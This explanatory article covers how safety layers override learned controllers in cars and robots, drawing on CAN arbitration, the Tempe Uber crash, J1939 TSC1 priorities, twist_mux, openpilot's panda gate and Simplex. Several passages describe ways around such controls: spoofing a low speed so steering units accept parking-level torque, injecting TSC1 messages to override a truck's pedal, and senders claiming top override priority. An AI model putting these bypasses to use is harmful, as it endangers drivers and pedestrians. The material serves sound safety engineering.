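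Many programs poll, meaning they check for new input at fixed intervals. Suppose the safety unit checks its sensor data every 10 milliseconds, the brake unit checks for messages equally often, and each program needs up to 1 millisecond to finish its work. An event that occurs just after a check can wait 10 milliseconds before the safety unit notices it and another millisecond before the request is in the queue. The bus adds 0.54 milliseconds, and the brake unit can take 11 more. The bus accounts for about 2% of the 22.54-millisecond total.

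If the arriving message triggers the brake unit's program directly, the second wait of up to 10 milliseconds disappears. The program may still have to wait for other work on the same processor, and the message's CAN identifier does not affect the order in which that processor runs its programs.

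## Does winning the bus mean controlling the actuator?

Winning the bus does not give a command control of the actuator, because arbitration only sets the order in which messages travel. A command that loses still arrives intact a fraction of a millisecond later. If the two commands contradict each other, the brake unit's own software determines what the brake does.

### The losing command arrives too

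Because a node that loses arbitration tries again when the bus is next idle, losing postpones its message but does not cancel it.

CAN guarantees that arbitration loses no information, so a message that loses is sent afterward. Designers want this for most traffic. A wheel-speed reading that loses to a brake request, for example, is still useful 0.3 milliseconds later. But if the losing message is a command that the safety layer should overrule, that command still reaches the brake.

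Arbitration does not choose between messages that have already arrived. The Bosch specification assigns that choice to a separate part of the node, the object layer, and leaves designers "much freedom" in how that layer works. A message's identifier does not indicate to a receiver that one command replaces another.

### Two brake commands every 10 milliseconds

Suppose a safety layer and a learned controller each send a brake command every 10 milliseconds on a 500 kbit/s bus. The safety layer has the lower identifier and commands full braking, while the learned controller commands no braking. The example rests on these assumptions:

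- Both commands become ready at the same instant in every cycle.
- Each frame has 8 data bytes and takes the maximum 0.27 milliseconds.
- The bus carries no other traffic, and no errors occur.
- The losing node automatically sends its frame again.
- The brake obeys the newest command at once and keeps to it until another arrives.

| Time (ms) | Event on the bus | Command the brake obeys |
|---|---|---|
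| 0 | Both nodes start and the safety layer wins | no braking (from the previous cycle) |
| 0.27 | Safety command arrives, learned command starts | full braking |
| 0.54 | Learned command arrives | no braking |
| 10 | Both nodes start again and the safety layer wins | no braking |
| 10.27 | Safety command arrives, learned command starts | full braking |

The safety layer wins every arbitration, but its command is in force only from 0.27 to 0.54 milliseconds into each 10-millisecond cycle, or about 3% of the time. Brakes need much longer than 0.27 milliseconds to build up pressure, so the car would hardly slow down.

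When two messages start simultaneously, winning arbitration is a disadvantage if the brake obeys the newest command. If the designers swapped the two identifiers, the safety layer would lose arbitration every time, so its command would arrive second, replace the learned one and stay in force for 9.73 milliseconds of every 10.

The safety layer can do even worse if the brake unit polls for messages. Suppose the unit reads its inbox once per cycle, 5 milliseconds after the two nodes start, and applies the newest command it finds. Both commands have arrived by then, and the learned controller's is always newer, so the brake never acts on the safety layer's command. If the unit read its inbox between 0.27 and 0.54 milliseconds after the start instead, it would always act on the safety layer's command.

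### Other timings give other results

Two separate computers would not stay in step for long. Each CAN node typically has its own clock, and Davis and colleagues note that these clocks may drift relative to one another. If the two clocks differ by 0.01%, the gap between the two commands changes by 1 millisecond every 10 seconds. Over 100 seconds, the share of time the safety command is in force would range from about 3% to about 97%. The safety layer would seem to work in a test drive that happened to fall in a favourable part of that period.

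The safety layer could also send more often. If it sent a command every 2 milliseconds, its commands would be in force about 83% of the time, because the next one would soon replace each learned command. This improvement comes from repetition, so the learned controller could cancel it by sending just as often. Bus priority alone would keep the learned command away from the brake only if the safety layer sent without a pause, about 3,700 times a second. It would then block every other lower-priority message, including sensor readings that the car needs.

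Engineers can turn off automatic retransmission. Microchip's *Disabled Automatic Retransmission*, a page from a chip manual, describes a mode in which the controller drops a frame that loses arbitration. This mode is for time-triggered communication, in which messages follow a timetable. Texas Instruments (2023) documents a similar setting. Both companies' chips retransmit automatically by default.

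With this setting, only the safety command would arrive if both commands started at the same time. But if the learned command became ready a millisecond later, the bus would be idle and the command would be sent without competition. The setting also stops the node from resending frames damaged by errors.

Something other than the bus therefore has to decide between the two commands. The brake unit can do this if it has a rule for ranking them, or a component between the controllers and the brake can pass on only one. In 2018, an experimental car whose brake unit had no such rule killed a pedestrian, although the missing rule was only part of what went wrong.

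### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo XC90 struck a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road with a 45 mph (72 km/h) speed limit, where there was no crosswalk. She died at the scene. An experimental driving system built by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was controlling the car, and a human operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it.

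The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, adopted its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), 20 months later. The report describes two systems in the car that could brake for a pedestrian.

Uber's system performed the whole driving task on routes the company had mapped in advance. It used a roof-mounted LiDAR, eight radars and a set of cameras. The other system, Volvo's City Safety, came with the car and combined a collision warning with automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when it predicts a collision. City Safety had a much narrower task than Uber's system and was the closest thing in the car to a separate safety layer.

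City Safety worked whenever a person drove. Volvo had given Uber access to it so that it would switch off automatically when Uber's system took over, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document. Both companies gave investigators two reasons for this arrangement:

- The Volvo and Uber radars operated on the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misinterpret the other's signals.
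- Volvo had not designed the brake module to assign priority if it received braking commands from both its own AEB and Uber's system.

The second reason is the problem from the two-command example. The brake module had no rule for choosing between the commands, whatever wiring carried them, and the companies dealt with the conflict by removing one sender. In its own analysis of the decision, the NTSB mentions only the radar interference, so it is hard to tell how much the missing rule influenced the decision.

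### One second without braking

With City Safety off, emergency braking depended on Uber's system and the operator. Uber had limited its system's deceleration to 7 m/s² (about 0.71 g) and the rate at which deceleration could change to 5 m/s³. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the system treated the situation as an emergency.

In an emergency, the system first held back its planned braking for one second. Uber called this delay "action suppression". While the system checked whether the hazard was real and calculated another path, the operator could take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the second began. Uber told investigators it was worried about false alarms, in which the system would brake or swerve violently for a hazard that did not exist.

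If the danger remained after one second, the system calculated whether braking within its limits could still prevent the collision. If so, it braked up to those limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

Braking could build up no faster than 5 m/s³, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its permitted deceleration of 7 m/s². In Tempe, the system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, so the car could not have reached that deceleration in time even without the one-second suppression.

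### The last 5.6 seconds

Investigators reconstructed the events from data that Uber's system had recorded. The table converts the NTSB's speeds to km/h.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | Classification | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | vehicle | no path predicted |
| 5.2 | 72 | unknown object | not moving |
| 4.2 | 72 | vehicle | not moving |
| 3.9 | 72 | vehicle | continuing along the lane to the car's left |
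| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | alternately vehicle and unknown object | alternately not moving and continuing along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 72 | bicycle | not moving |
| 2.5 | 72 | bicycle | continuing along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 70 | unknown object | not moving, partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 70 | bicycle | in the car's path; emergency recognised, suppression begins |
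| 0.2 | 65 | bicycle | suppression ends; alert sounds, system plans gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 63 | – | operator takes the steering wheel, which disengages the system |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The system had slowed down earlier for a right turn at the next intersection, not in response to the pedestrian.

The sensors had detected the woman when she was about 107 metres away. The system never classified her as a pedestrian, and each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her movement across the road and treated her as a new object. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow that lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Uber had not programmed it to account for the possibility that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might intend to cross. Uber's cars had travelled this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told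 investigators that they encountered people crossing between intersections.

The operator was streaming a television show on a phone. She looked down towards it about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin a response that prevented the crash. At the speed it was travelling, the car could have stopped in 2.1 seconds with full braking.

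### What Volvo's system might have done

Volvo later simulated how City Safety would have reacted. Its engineers created 20 variations of the woman's movement, with different walking speeds and crossing angles, and assumed that the driver did nothing. In the simulation, the system detected from 50 metres away that she was on a collision course. It warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began to brake 1.4 seconds before it.

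The car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk out of its path. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h), compared with 39 mph (63 km/h) in the actual crash.

The timing makes this result plausible. The recorded speeds put the car about 26 metres from the point of impact when the simulated braking began. In tests on that road, full braking produced an average deceleration of 0.92 g. At that rate, a car travelling at 70 km/h stops in about 21 metres, not counting brake response time. When Uber's system sounded its alert, the car was less than 4 metres from the point of impact.

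Volvo's model assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that the woman walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The car was also travelling at the upper end of City Safety's speed range, since its pedestrian function worked up to 43 mph (69 km/h).

Physical tests offer some independent support. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car at the same speed and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The European testing programme Euro NCAP had tested a different Volvo with the same generation of technology, and when driven at up to 60 km/h, that car avoided an adult crossing the road. The NTSB concluded that a standard XC90 with City Safety active might have prevented the crash or at least made it less severe.

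### What caused the crash

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It said Uber contributed by assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually worked. Other contributing factors were that the pedestrian, whose blood contained a high level of methamphetamine, crossed outside a crosswalk, and that Arizona's transport department did not oversee such tests sufficiently.

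This list does not include the missing priority rule. A rule alone would not have made City Safety available, because Uber would still have had to deal with the radar interference and leave the system on. An attentive operator could have prevented the crash without City Safety, and a better version of Uber's own system might have too. The NTSB found that Uber removed a layer of protection without fully replacing City Safety's capabilities, which increased the risk of testing on public roads.

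The investigators were less critical of action suppression in itself. They accepted that briefly holding back a planned manoeuvre may be reasonable in an experimental system, where engineers expect false alarms. They objected to combining it with a design that did not brake hard when a crash had become unavoidable.

### The later fix

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h). It had gradually shortened the suppression period and then removed it. The system could now brake hard to make an impact less severe. Uber had also raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up from 5 to 20 m/s³, which lets the car reach a deceleration of 7 m/s² in 0.35 seconds. Uber reported that false alarms caused no increase in hard braking, but this result covered only these low speeds.

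The system also kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. When Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through software from September 2018, the system recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began to brake more than 4 seconds before it, early enough to prevent the collision. This was Uber's own simulation, and the software included other changes, some of which the company had planned before the crash.

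City Safety's collision warning and AEB now stayed on while Uber's system drove. Uber moved its radars to a different frequency, which solved the interference. It also worked with Volvo on a rule for when both systems commanded braking. Which system had priority under this rule depended on the circumstances at that moment, according to the NTSB, whereas a CAN identifier gives a message the same rank in every situation.

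## How can a design make the safety command prevail?

Uber and Volvo eventually had to agree on a rule for two systems that could both brake the same car. To enforce such a rule, engineers can have the brake or engine control unit rank the commands it receives, use a selector that forwards commands from only one source, or put a gate between the learned controller and the bus. The choice determines which parts have to work correctly and how a faulty or careless sender can get around the rule.

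### A second priority inside the message

Trucks, buses and construction machines commonly use SAE J1939, a standard that defines the content of CAN messages so that parts from different manufacturers can work together. Several units on such a machine may have to control the engine. For example, a machine controller may set the engine's speed while the transmission has to reduce the engine's torque during a gear change.

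J1939 has a message for this purpose called Torque/Speed Control 1 (TSC1), which a unit should send every 10 milliseconds. Perkins' *Electronic Application & Installation Manual* (2023), which covers small diesel engines for farm and industrial machines, gives TSC1's main fields.

| Field | Length | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Override control mode | 2 bits | 00 no override, 01 speed control, 10 torque control, 11 speed or torque limit |
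| Override control mode priority | 2 bits | 00 highest, 01 high, 10 medium, 11 low |
| Requested speed or speed limit | 16 bits | 0 to 8,032 rpm in steps of 0.125 |
| Requested torque or torque limit | 8 bits | −125% to +125% in steps of 1% |

All four fields are in the message's data, so they don't affect arbitration. As Vector's *SAE J1939* explains, the standard divides CAN's 29-bit identifier into several parts, including the bus priority and the sender's address. The priority comes first and runs from 0 (most urgent) to 7. TSC1 normally has priority 3.

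Suppose a learned controller has the address 0x03, a safety layer has 0x17, and both send TSC1 to the engine. Their identifiers, 0x0C000003 and 0x0C000017, differ only in the address, so the learned controller, which has the lower one, wins arbitration whenever the two start together. But if the learned command has override priority 11 and the safety command has 00, which is higher, the engine follows the safety layer. Under Perkins' rule for several senders, the command with the highest override priority wins, whichever message came first.

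Under this rule, both commands still arrive over the bus, and the engine's control unit has to keep the latest one from each sender to compare them. In *TSC1 CAN message queue*, Idrici asked how to program such a receiver on an industrial controller. Gustav Widén of the manufacturer's support staff replied that the controller stores only the newest matching frame. If its program runs every 50 milliseconds and a frame arrives every 10, the program misses four out of five frames. If two senders share one storage place, the safety command could be among the missed frames. Widén pointed out that the programmer can set up a separate storage place for each sender's address.

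### The sender chooses its own rank

The main weakness of this design is that each sender writes its own override priority. Perkins' control unit accepts TSC1 from any address except its own, so a simple programming error could make a learned controller's computer mark every command as highest priority.

A programmer could easily make this error by copying the sample message that Perkins prints and changing only the speed, because the sample has the highest priority. It requests 1,300 rpm, and its first byte is 01, which sets the two mode bits to 01 (speed control) and the two priority bits to 00 (highest).

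J1939 protects TSC1 against some other faults. The last byte can hold a counter and a checksum. The counter runs from 0 to 7 and then restarts, so a receiver can detect a faulty sender that repeats the same frame. The sender calculates the checksum from the rest of the message, which lets a receiver detect altered data, but the checksum has only eight possible values. Both checks are optional, and Perkins' control unit skips them if the sender fills the byte with 1s.

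Vector also describes a stricter method, in which the sender transmits a separate safety header before each critical message. The header contains a 32-bit checksum and a copy of the message's identifier without its three priority bits. With these checks, a receiver can establish that a message arrived as the sender wrote it, but not whether the sender was allowed to use the message's priority.

The rank of a TSC1 command matters more because the engine gives TSC1 priority over the accelerator pedal. On Perkins engines, TSC1 overrides every other speed input, and Volvo Penta's *Engine control interface, Speed control* (2015) gives the same order for marine engines. Any device on the bus that can send a valid TSC1 message can therefore override the operator's pedal input. Burakova, Hass and colleagues showed this in *Truck Hacking* (2016) by sending their own messages on a truck's network.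 The trade outlet Fully Loaded reported that, of 11 message types related to acceleration, only TSC1 gave them control of the powertrain. Volvo Penta's *General Information* (2015) warns that connecting other makers' equipment to the bus always puts the system's safety at risk.

A safety layer can use TSC1 to set a limit instead of a speed. With a limit of 1,800 rpm, the pedal works normally up to that speed and has no effect beyond it. Perkins also lets one unit control the speed while another limits the torque, but the two messages must come from different addresses and carry different purpose codes. If another unit's speed command carries the code meant for the limit, the engine follows that command and does not apply the safety layer's torque limit.

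The ranking also takes time. On average, a Perkins control unit takes 52 milliseconds to change its target speed after a TSC1 request, and the engine takes longer to reach that speed. The 52-millisecond average doesn't meet the requirement for a known maximum. By comparison, a 500 kbit/s bus delays a top-priority message with a 29-bit identifier by at most 0.64 milliseconds if there are no errors.

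J1939 has a separate message for brakes, the external brake request (XBR), which another unit can send to the brake controller to slow the vehicle. According to Vector, XBR uses the same kind of checksum as TSC1. Since the engine and the brakes have separate control units, ranking commands inside each one does not settle every conflict. The engine could receive a valid command to speed up while the brakes receive a valid command to slow down. Each unit would then have only one command and nothing to rank, so some part of the vehicle has to coordinate the two. SAE International, the standards body behind J1939, has a separate report on acceleration and deceleration control in heavy trucks and buses, *Heavy Vehicle Controls Prioritization and Conflict Resolution* (2026), which it revised in March.

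### A selector that forwards one source

A selector receives the commands from all sources and passes one to the actuator. Because the actuator receives only that command, it needs no ranking rule of its own.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed an influential early design of this kind, the subsumption architecture, in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1986). Its control layers run at the same time. The lowest keeps the robot from hitting things, the next makes it wander, and a third makes it explore. A higher layer can suppress a signal in a lower one by replacing it with its own for a fixed period, or inhibit a signal by blocking it without a replacement. The lower layer keeps running, and its signals take effect again when the period ends.

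This design ranks its layers in the opposite order from what a safety layer needs, because the more capable layer overrides the simpler one. Brooks did exempt the halt signal from this ranking. When the sonar detected an object straight ahead, the lowest layer sent that signal directly to the motor module, and the wandering layer did not suppress it. The halt signal resembles a modern safety layer more than the architecture's well-known ranking does.

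Many robots use a simpler selector called *twist_mux*, which is part of the software collection around ROS, the Robot Operating System. The manufacturer PAL Robotics describes it in its documentation. A "twist" is a command that contains a speed and a turning rate. Each source of commands has a timeout and a fixed priority from 0 to 255, and the higher number wins, unlike in CAN.

When a command arrives, twist_mux goes through these steps:

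1. It finds the sources that have sent a command within their timeouts.
2. It leaves out any source that a lock, a separate on/off signal, currently blocks.
3. It picks the remaining source with the highest priority.
4. If the new command came from that source, it forwards the command unchanged. Otherwise, it discards the command.

In a typical configuration, autonomous navigation has priority 10, a keyboard has 90 and a joystick has 100, all with a timeout of 0.5 seconds. A person who moves the joystick takes control at once, and navigation resumes half a second after the last joystick command.

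In the earlier example of two brake commands every 10 milliseconds, the safety layer controlled the brake only about 3% of the time. With a selector that ranks the safety layer higher and has a timeout of 0.5 seconds, the brake follows the safety layer from its first command on. The selector discards every command from the learned controller until the safety layer has sent no command for half a second.

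Because of the timeout, the safety layer must repeat its command for as long as the danger lasts. After a single "stop", the robot would stand still for half a second and then follow the learned controller again. The safety layer must also send nothing when there is no danger, since any command from it blocks the learned controller. A lock avoids this second problem. A lock with priority 100 blocks all sources below 100 without sending a speed of its own, and designers can set it to engage if its signal stops arriving.

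The selector compares the priorities of sources and does not check their commands, so a joystick with priority 100 can drive the robot into a wall, and a safety layer ranked below it could not stop it. Designers disagree about whether a person should have the highest priority. In the typical configuration above, people rank highest. *Parameters for cmd_vel_mux* (meirela, 2016) quotes the settings of a similar selector in which a "safe reactive controller" has priority 10 and the keyboard has 7, so the program can overrule the operator.

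Another drawback of selecting whole commands is that the safety layer must supply a turning rate even when it only has to reduce the speed, because its twist replaces the entire learned command. If it sends a turning rate of zero in a bend, the robot slows down but drives straight instead of following the bend.

The ranking holds only if the selector's program, its configuration file and the computer it runs on all work. In tests on a lightly loaded desktop processor, twist_mux added less than 1 millisecond of delay, but those tests don't guarantee a maximum. The selector is also easy to bypass, because ROS by default lets any program send on any channel, so a navigation program can send its commands directly to the motor controller. This can happen by accident, for example if someone leaves an old setting in place after adding the selector.

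### A gate in front of the bus

A design can remove the learned controller's direct route to the bus by connecting it only through the safety layer. openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, works this way. Its neural network runs on the main computer, and a microcontroller board called the panda connects that computer to the car. The panda runs its own firmware, which is much smaller than the main computer's software.

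According to *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, the panda blocks control messages from the CAN bus while its variable controls_allowed is false. The driver sets this variable to true by turning on cruise control and to false by cancelling cruise control. Pressing the brake must always cancel it immediately. In the standard version, pressing the accelerator cancels it too, but a setting lets the driver accelerate while openpilot stays engaged.

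A blocked message never takes part in arbitration, so its identifier makes no difference. Repeating the message doesn't open the gate either. For commands that should not go out at all, blocking them is stronger than any ranking at the receiver, because the brake or steering unit never receives them.

When controls_allowed is true, a second set of rules limits what the messages may request. comma.ai's current documentation page, *Safety*, bases these limits on two international standards, ISO 15622 for adaptive cruise control and ISO 11270 for lane keeping. For steering, the result is that the car needs 0.9 seconds at the maximum permitted command to move 1 metre sideways. If the sideways acceleration *a* is constant, it follows from the distance *d* and the time *t*:

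*a* = 2*d* / *t*<sup>2</sup> = 2 × 1 / 0.9<sup>2</sup> ≈ 2.5 m/s<sup>2</sup>

A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres of space on each side. At this acceleration, it reaches the lane marking in 0.8 seconds. The limit keeps the network from jerking the wheel, but if the network wrongly steers as hard as the limit allows, the driver still has less than a second to correct it.

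comma.ai's engineers state that "none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network". This is a reasonable claim for the two functions that the panda enforces. Whatever the network does, the driver can take over by pressing the brake, and the car can't change its path faster than the limits allow. The claim doesn't mean that the network's mistakes are harmless. If the network fails to notice a stationary lorry, it may send no braking command, and the panda will not send one either. The panda can only hold commands back, so the driver has to brake.

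The safety model therefore depends on an attentive driver. It also assumes, as comma.ai states, that in a driver-assistance system of this type "doing nothing is always a safe option". That is plausible when a driver is ready to act. But a driverless car that does nothing in a motorway bend will leave the road, so a gate that can only block commands would not be enough. The gate would need a backup controller that takes over, as in the Simplex architecture.

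The panda also can't ensure that the driver is paying attention. A camera-based program on the main computer checks whether the driver is watching the road. comma.ai says driver alertness is necessary but not sufficient for safe use, so part of the safety case depends on software outside the panda, even if the panda works perfectly.

### Ways around the gate

The panda also relies on the car's own equipment. openpilot is supposed to use only the messages that carmakers designed for driver assistance, and the power steering unit limits how much torque those messages can request, usually according to speed. The steering unit's limit matters because the steering motor is strong enough to overpower a driver. Power steering has to meet ASIL D, the strictest safety level for car electronics, and the panda was not built to that level.

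Some amateur projects have bypassed the steering unit's limit by using the commands for automatic parking. Parking requires much more torque than motorway driving, so the steering unit accepts these commands only at low speed. The projects send it a false speed, such as 5 mph, while the car is travelling much faster. The steering unit still follows its rules, but it turns the wheel far too hard for the car's real speed. comma.ai's engineers tried this with a Toyota Prius on a closed airstrip and expected the car to flip. A gate in front of the bus can prevent this attack only if its rules forbid both the parking commands and the false speed messages.

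People can also change the gate itself, because openpilot is open source and anyone may publish a modified version. comma.ai requires these versions to keep the driver monitoring and the checks against excessive steering and acceleration. Developers who alter the safety code must keep and pass all the safety tests and add tests for their changes, and they may not use the openpilot name. comma.ai bans violators from its servers, but the modified software can still drive a car.

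### What to do with two different commands

Wherever the rule sits, the designers still have to decide how to combine the commands. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and a stationary obstacle is 40 metres ahead. To stop in time, it needs a deceleration of at least

*v*<sup>2</sup> / 2*d* = 20<sup>2</sup> / (2 × 40) = 5 m/s<sup>2</sup>

The safety layer calculates this and requests an acceleration of −5 m/s<sup>2</sup>. The learned controller may have missed the obstacle and request +1, or it may have noticed it and request −8. In a third situation the road is clear, the safety layer requests nothing, and the learned controller brakes at −8 by mistake. Four common rules give the following results:

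- "Replace" means that the safety layer's command takes the place of the learned one whenever the safety layer detects danger.
- "Block" means that the safety layer discards a learned command that would lead to a collision, and the car then rolls on at constant speed.
- "Clip" means that the safety layer changes any learned command outside a fixed range to the nearest permitted value. The range here is −3.5 to +2 m/s<sup>2</sup>.
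- "Stronger braking" means that the brake follows whichever command is lower.

The brakes respond immediately in this example, and all accelerations are in m/s<sup>2</sup>.

| Rule | Obstacle, learned command +1 | Obstacle, learned command −8 | Clear road, learned command −8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | −5, stops after 40 m | −5, stops after 40 m | −8 |
| Block | 0, hits obstacle at 72 km/h | −8, stops after 25 m | −8 |
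| Clip | +1, hits obstacle at 79 km/h | −3.5, hits obstacle at 39 km/h | −3.5 |
| Stronger braking | −5, stops after 40 m | −8, stops after 25 m | −8 |

Blocking prevents the acceleration but doesn't stop the car, so it works only if doing nothing is safe. Clipping is the only one of the four rules that reduces the effect of the false alarm. But its fixed range limits all extreme commands, including emergency braking, so it also turns a correct emergency stop into a crash.

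Replacing the command prevents both collisions but leaves no margin in the second case, because it weakens the learned controller's braking from 8 to 5 m/s<sup>2</sup>. If the safety layer has overestimated the distance by 5 metres, the car hits the obstacle at about 25 km/h, although the learned command would have stopped it with 10 metres to spare. Taking the stronger braking avoids this loss. Its formula is also very simple:

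*a*<sub>out</sub> = min(*a*<sub>learned</sub>, *a*<sub>safety</sub>)

When the safety layer sends no request, the learned command passes through. But either system can brake the car by mistake, so their false alarms add up.

Designers can combine clipping with the stronger-braking rule, but they should clip the learned command first and then take the stronger braking. The car then brakes at −5 in both obstacle cases. If they take the stronger braking first and clip the result, the safety layer's command shrinks to −3.5 and the car hits the obstacle at 39 km/h. A limit meant for the learned controller should therefore apply only to that controller's commands.

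In a machine with two throttles, a Perkins engine follows the larger request by default, but the machine's designers can have it follow the smaller one instead. The default suits an operator who has two ways to speed up the engine, but it would defeat a safety layer that used one throttle to slow the engine down.

No such formula exists for steering. If the learned controller steers left around an obstacle and the safety layer steers right, neither command is more cautious, and averaging them leads into the obstacle. The designers have to choose one complete path or limit the safety layer to braking.

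### What carmakers disclose

Companies that combine learned and rule-based software in road vehicles describe their designs in much less detail than comma.ai does. In *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo describes a learned model that generates both the car's path and signals for validating it on board. Waymo does not explain whether the check can replace a path or only reject it, or what the car does after a rejection.

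NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz run two complete systems side by side in the driver-assistance version of the new CLA: a learned system that handles everything from sensor data to the planned path, and a conventional one that NVIDIA presents as a safety guardrail. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the CES trade show in January 2026 that a separate evaluator lets the learned system drive when it has high confidence that this is safe and otherwise falls back on the conventional system.

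Neither company has explained how the evaluator measures confidence, how quickly it can switch, or what happens if the two systems disagree while confidence is high. In Huang's description, the conventional system has no fixed priority. It takes over only if the evaluator judges the situation correctly, so the evaluator needs at least as much verification as the conventional system.

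## How early must the safety layer act?

A safety command can override every conflicting learned command and still fail to prevent a collision, because the car may already be too close to the obstacle to stop when the command reaches the brake. Designers therefore have to work out the last moment at which the backup manoeuvre would still succeed, and make sure the safety layer acts before then.

### Stopping from 72 km/h

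Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 7 m/s<sup>2</sup>. With the brakes fully on, it needs

*v*<sup>2</sup> / 2*a* = 20<sup>2</sup> / (2 × 7) = 28.6 metres

to stop. But the car also covers some distance before the brakes are fully on. The table assumes typical values for the delays in the sensor, the safety layer and the brake. The bus delay is the calculated maximum for a top-priority message at 500 kbit/s with one transmission error.

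| Step | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor measures the distance | 100 ms | 2.00 m |
| Safety layer runs its next check | 10 ms | 0.20 m |
| Brake request crosses the bus | 0.87 ms | 0.02 m |
| Brake builds up pressure | 200 ms | 4.00 m |
| Car brakes to a standstill | 2,857 ms | 28.57 m |
| Total | 3,168 ms | 34.79 m |

The bus accounts for less than 2 centimetres of the 34.8 metres. A sensor that needed 50 milliseconds instead of 100 would save a metre. If the designers ignored the delays and set the trigger at 28.6 metres, the brake request would still win arbitration, but the car would hit the obstacle at 34 km/h.

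In general, the safety layer has to request full braking as soon as

*d* ≤ *v* × *t*<sub>delay</sub> + *v*<sup>2</sup> / 2*a* + *m*

Here *d* is the measured distance to a stationary obstacle, *t*<sub>delay</sub> is the sum of the longest delays, *a* is the deceleration the car can achieve on the current road surface, and *m* is a margin for measurement errors. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s<sup>2</sup>, the trigger distance rises from 34.8 to 56.2 metres, excluding the margin.

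For simplicity, the formula assumes that the brake has no effect until it reaches full pressure. If the pressure rises evenly over the 200 milliseconds, the car needs about 2 metres less to stop. The formula also assumes that the car holds its speed until then, but the learned controller may still be accelerating. If the car accelerates at 2 m/s<sup>2</sup> for the whole delay, it needs 1.9 metres more.

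A very large margin would prevent late braking, but it would also make the safety layer interrupt ordinary driving. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the developers of Auto GCAS, a collision-avoidance system for fighter aircraft, limited how early it could act. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and began a recovery when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the developers considered an automatic recovery unobtrusive if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when the aircraft could still clear the ground.

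### The recoverable set

A car can be unsafe before it hits anything. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet (0.6 metres) from a wall and moving towards it at 100 mph (161 km/h). No command can prevent the crash. A car braking at 7 m/s<sup>2</sup> with no delay can stop within that distance only from about 10 km/h or less.

The recoverable set contains the states from which the backup controller can still keep the machine safe. For the braking car, a state is a distance and a speed, and the formula above gives the edge of the set. With the delays from the table and no extra margin, a car 20 metres from the obstacle is in the set at speeds up to 53 km/h. The set depends on the backup controller. One that could also steer around the obstacle could take over later.

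Few machines have a recoverable set as simple as this. Engineers can calculate the set in advance, so the safety layer needs only a quick check while the machine is running. For complicated machines, however, they usually obtain a cautious approximation that is much smaller than the true set, so the safety layer intervenes earlier than it needs to. Alternatively, the safety layer can simulate the backup manoeuvre in every cycle and check that it ends safely. This takes more computing time, and the prediction becomes less reliable as the manoeuvre gets longer.

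### How the Simplex architecture uses it

The Simplex architecture began as a way to replace software in a factory or defence system without shutting the system down. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a line manager who blocked a proven improvement to a production process because the last attempt to change the control program had stopped the process and cost thousands of dollars.

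A common protection against failures was to run copies of one program on several computers and follow the majority. This does not make upgrades safer, because a new version has no effect until it runs on most of the computers, and then the system follows its commands even when a bug makes them wrong. Simplex instead allows two different programs to give different commands, as long as both meet the same safety requirements.

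Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and explains it with a sorting task. One program sorts quickly but nobody has been able to verify it, while another is slow but proven correct. A small verified program lets the fast one rearrange the items but not change them, then checks that they are in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program does the sorting.

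Checking a sorted list is easy, but there is often no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha's solution is to check the consequences instead. A command of unknown quality may go ahead if the backup controller could still recover from the state it leads to. Each cycle then has four steps:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The safety layer predicts the state that the machine will be in after one cycle of that command.
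3. If the predicted state is in the recoverable set, the actuator carries out the command.
4. Otherwise the backup controller takes over.

Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a second one based on the much older control laws of the 747. While the main controller is flying the aircraft, it should stay within the range of conditions in which the second can keep the aircraft stable. Neither is a learned controller, but researchers now recommend the same arrangement for learned ones. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* uses Simplex as the runtime safety layer for machines that rely on large general-purpose neural networks.

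### Why the check has to look ahead

If the safety layer tested only the current state, it would approve a state just inside the recoverable set. The learned controller would then run the machine for another full cycle, and by the next check the machine could be outside the set. The backup controller would take over promptly, but it could not recover from that state.

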